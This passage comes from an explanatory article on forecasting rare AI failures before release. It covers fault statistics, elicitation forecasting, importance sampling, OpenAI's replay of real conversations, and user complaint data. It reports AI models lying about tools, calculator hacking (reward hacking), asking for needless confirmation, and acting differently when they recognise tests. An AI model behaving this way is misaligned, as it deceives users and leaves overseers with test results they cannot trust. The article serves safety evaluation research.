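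1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%

A fault that occurs about once in every 100,000 conversations will occur about 100 times in 10 million conversations with users. Users could easily conclude that the model had developed a new problem after release, although the rate never changed.

A test that finds no faults still puts an upper limit on the fault rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no faults in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no faults in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

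| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate | Faults at that rate in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |

The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the tester recognises every fault. A tester who catches only half of them has to double the limit to 6/n. Most benchmarks aren't random samples of real use, so finding no faults on one doesn't establish this limit for live conversations.

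Measuring how often a rare fault occurs takes more data than detecting it, as with rare successes on a benchmark. For a fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, measuring the rate to within about 20% takes about 2.5 million conversations.

### Forecasting from near misses

A small test can provide more information if the tester measures how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the ten-thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the level that only 1 query in n reaches, then

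−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the formula shrinks it by another third for each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 100,000 should then reach about 1.7%, and one in a million about 6.5%.

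The researchers fitted the constants to the ten riskiest queries in a test set. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among up to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This is imprecise, but an ordinary test in which every attempt failed would have given only an upper limit on the risk.

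Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when some query would succeed more often than not. They also point out that many small risks add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

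*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a cheaper way to measure the probability for a single query. The method, importance sampling, uses a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration by giving each answer a weight:

weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

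Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time. Each occurrence then gets a weight of 0.0001, the ratio of the two rates. A hundred samples from the altered model will contain about ten such answers, and multiplying that 10% rate by the weight gives the correct estimate of 0.001%. Sampling the original model directly would take about 100,000 attempts to produce one such answer. But the estimate will be too low if the original model also fails in ways that the altered one rarely does.

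Both methods need a description of the behaviour and a set of queries that resembles real use. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users start asking for different things.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has an obvious source of realistic queries in its users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure for testing a new model on them:

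1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for the graders, which are also language models, and count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
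5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on its live conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

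The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results couldn't have influenced the April forecasts, so those forecasts are a fair test of accuracy, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

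### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Among categories of disallowed content whose rate in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, while the existing tests did so 54% of the time.

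These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. The methods disagreed five times, and the simulation was right every time. If the two were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 32. Three of the five disagreements were about extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change. The live rates for this content were also tiny, and a rate of 2 per 100,000 is only about four conversations in a sample of 200,000.

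Failure rates on difficult prompts can also move in the opposite direction from those in live use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the rate in live use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies. A model can get worse at the hardest cases while improving on the ordinary ones that make up most of its use. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra system card that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic.

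Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and live rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and they tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The following table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

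| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been very useful, especially the threefold rise in lying about tools. The last three would have misled the company. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measured how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. The forecast for fabricated facts worsened the average most, and without it the simulation would have scored better than assuming no change.

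The simulation did better where rates changed substantially, winning in 8 of the 11 categories that moved by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about these large changes, which an assumption of no change can never predict. But this grouping depends on what happened after release. A developer looking at a forecast beforehand can't tell whether a predicted change is real or an error in the simulation.

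The advantage over difficult prompts is also somewhat fragile. In a comparison of predicted rates, the March forecasts were not significantly better (p = 0.13), but the April ones were (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse, which left p at 0.047. So the only GPT-5.4 forecasts made entirely before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

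### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning the model exploits a flaw in what training rewards. No earlier model had shown calculator hacking, so nobody had written a test for it.

Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and report that it would have found the habit before the release. This is the best evidence that replayed conversations can reveal a kind of failure nobody has thought to measure. However, it is only one example of a fairly common behaviour, and it was found in retrospect.

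The audit of live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The researchers take this to rule out any new kind that occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies. With 700,000 conversations, the 3/n rule would give a limit of about 0.0004%. Their limit is nearly seven times higher because they assumed that the audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. They also assumed that the audit never misses anything that appears ten times or more, but rediscovering one habit isn't enough to establish that.

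Detecting calculator hacking was easier than predicting its rate. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall sharply in GPT-5.4, to 1.7 per 100,000, but it tripled to 35.2.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Since the model and the users are the same, any difference between those replies and the live ones must come from the environment or from chance. The difference between simulations on old and new conversations measures the effect of the change in conversations.

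Suppose the live rate is 30 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 on the new model's conversations and 15 on the old model's. The simulated environment lowers the forecast to a third of the live rate, and using the old traffic then raises it by half. The resulting forecast is half the live rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, the total error doesn't show the full size of either one.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the software that served users, a mismatch they have since fixed. This makes the method more promising than its worst forecasts suggest, but they haven't yet published forecasts of a later release's live ChatGPT rates to confirm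 the improvement.

Traffic also affects the misbehaviour rate. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so users' behaviour may not explain all the variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

Agents are harder to simulate because their replies depend on files, websites and other programs. Developers also can't safely try out an untested model on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with the company's coding agent, Codex. At first, a model comparing a real record with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give,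 when the imitator also had the original record, the project's code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. But the judge and the imitator were both GPT-5.4, so they might have overlooked the same flaws.

OpenAI now uses simulation routinely. For GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations before release. For GPT-6 Astra, it used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

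### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy identified almost every conventional test as a test. It also labeled about one in twenty real conversations as tests, and about the same share of simulated ones. Some of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

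Tests can understate misbehaviour if a model behaves better when it classifies a conversation as a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 2% of the rest. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, its measured rate will be about 0.12%. If it also classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its live rate will be about 1.9%, or 16 times as high. Adding more test questions of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, because they would still differ from real use.

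A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without thinking about tests while it works. The copy of GPT-5.2 often relied on superficial clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In conventional alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, the model's written reasoning discussed how its work would be checked well over half the time, but it did so in only about one in a thousand real conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests.

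According to the AI news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that the newer GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in the tests were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

Simulation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models sometimes suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulation, when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. Developers particularly want to know how an agent behaves in those situations.

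### Counting users' complaints

Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations, but they can read public complaints. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and used a language model to sort the problems into seven types of risk. After filtering, they had 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. Across the seven chatbots combined, the most common complaint was unreliable or incorrect answers. People also mentioned safety and fairness relatively often when discussing GPT models, privacy when discussing Gemini, and security when discussing Claude.

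These differences might reflect the chatbots or the people who discuss them. The researchers collected top-ranking posts, which had already attracted attention, and dropped comments of ten words or fewer. They also didn't know how many conversations people had with the chatbots in total, so they couldn't calculate failure rates from the complaints.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a more technical group, people who run open models on their own computers, in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*. From 5,302 GitHub reports, they identified 705 genuine failures. Crashes made up 61.1% of these, and most of the causes were in the surrounding software or the user's settings. An ordinary benchmark score wouldn't reveal these problems, because the model must already be running before testers can score it.

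The study also shows that the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of failures. DeepSeek's projects had about five times as many GitHub stars, a sign of popularity, as Qwen's, but supplied only 86 of the failures in the study, compared with Qwen's 449. Yu and colleagues attribute such differences to community size, release dates and popularity, and don't treat them as evidence that one model is less reliable.

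Users are also more likely to report visible failures than hidden ones. Suppose a program crashes 100 times and users report half the crashes, while the model invents a fact 10,000 times and users report one in a thousand. The reports will show 50 crashes and 10 invented facts, although invented facts were a hundred times as common.

OpenAI's search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened avoids part of this bias. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. In one, the model wrote a spreadsheet command that deleted whole rows when the user may have meant only certain cells. The mistake became clear only when the user complained that the data had gone. The method is good for finding such cases, but users who enjoy a harmful answer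 may show no displeasure, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update.

### A version for outsiders

Outsiders can also run a simulation if they have suitable conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with rates in live use.

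The old conversations from WildChat were surprisingly useful. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in tests using WildChat at a rate similar to that in live use.

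Forecasts were much worse for six categories involving tools and longer tasks. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made it about three times harder to estimate how often models concealed their uncertainty.

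Sheahan and Carroll then ranked models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Their ranking and one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing high-stakes test scenarios, had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether both methods measure serious misalignment or mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. An outsider could repeat this ranking, but only a company with live data can check whether forecasts from public conversations are right.

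### What a replay leaves out

Even OpenAI's own sample excluded business customers, developers who build on its models, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may discuss more sensitive matters in temporary chats, so models could misbehave more or less often there, and the forecasts can't show which.

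The same automated graders produced both the forecast and the live rate, so a grader that missed half of all lies would miss them both times, and the forecast could still look perfect. False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. If 5 replies in 100,000 are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 10 others, two thirds of the flags are mistakes. Halving the true rate would then reduce the number of flags from 15 to 12.5, a drop of only a sixth. OpenAI had validated its graders, but for dishonesty they also rely on the model's written reasoning being a fair record of what it intends.

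The simulation generates only one reply per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several replies, but the simulation could still miss a fault that builds up over many messages. Longer tasks can reveal failures, as they did with the long-running model that posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI says its evaluations before deployment had not captured the failures it saw when staff used that model, partly because a persistent model has more chances to take unwanted actions.

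Past conversations also reflect what people thought an older model could do. Few users would give a chatbot a day-long software project if they knew it would stop after ten minutes, so replaying their messages can't show how a more capable model handles such projects. The four releases in the study were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if models' abilities changed suddenly.

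OpenAI suggests that simulation could measure any property of a released model, which would include new abilities, but the study looked only for misbehaviour. Simulation would reveal an ability such as breaking historical ciphers only if the old conversations included some in which a user had given a cipher to a model that couldn't solve it, and if the graders noticed that the new answer was right.
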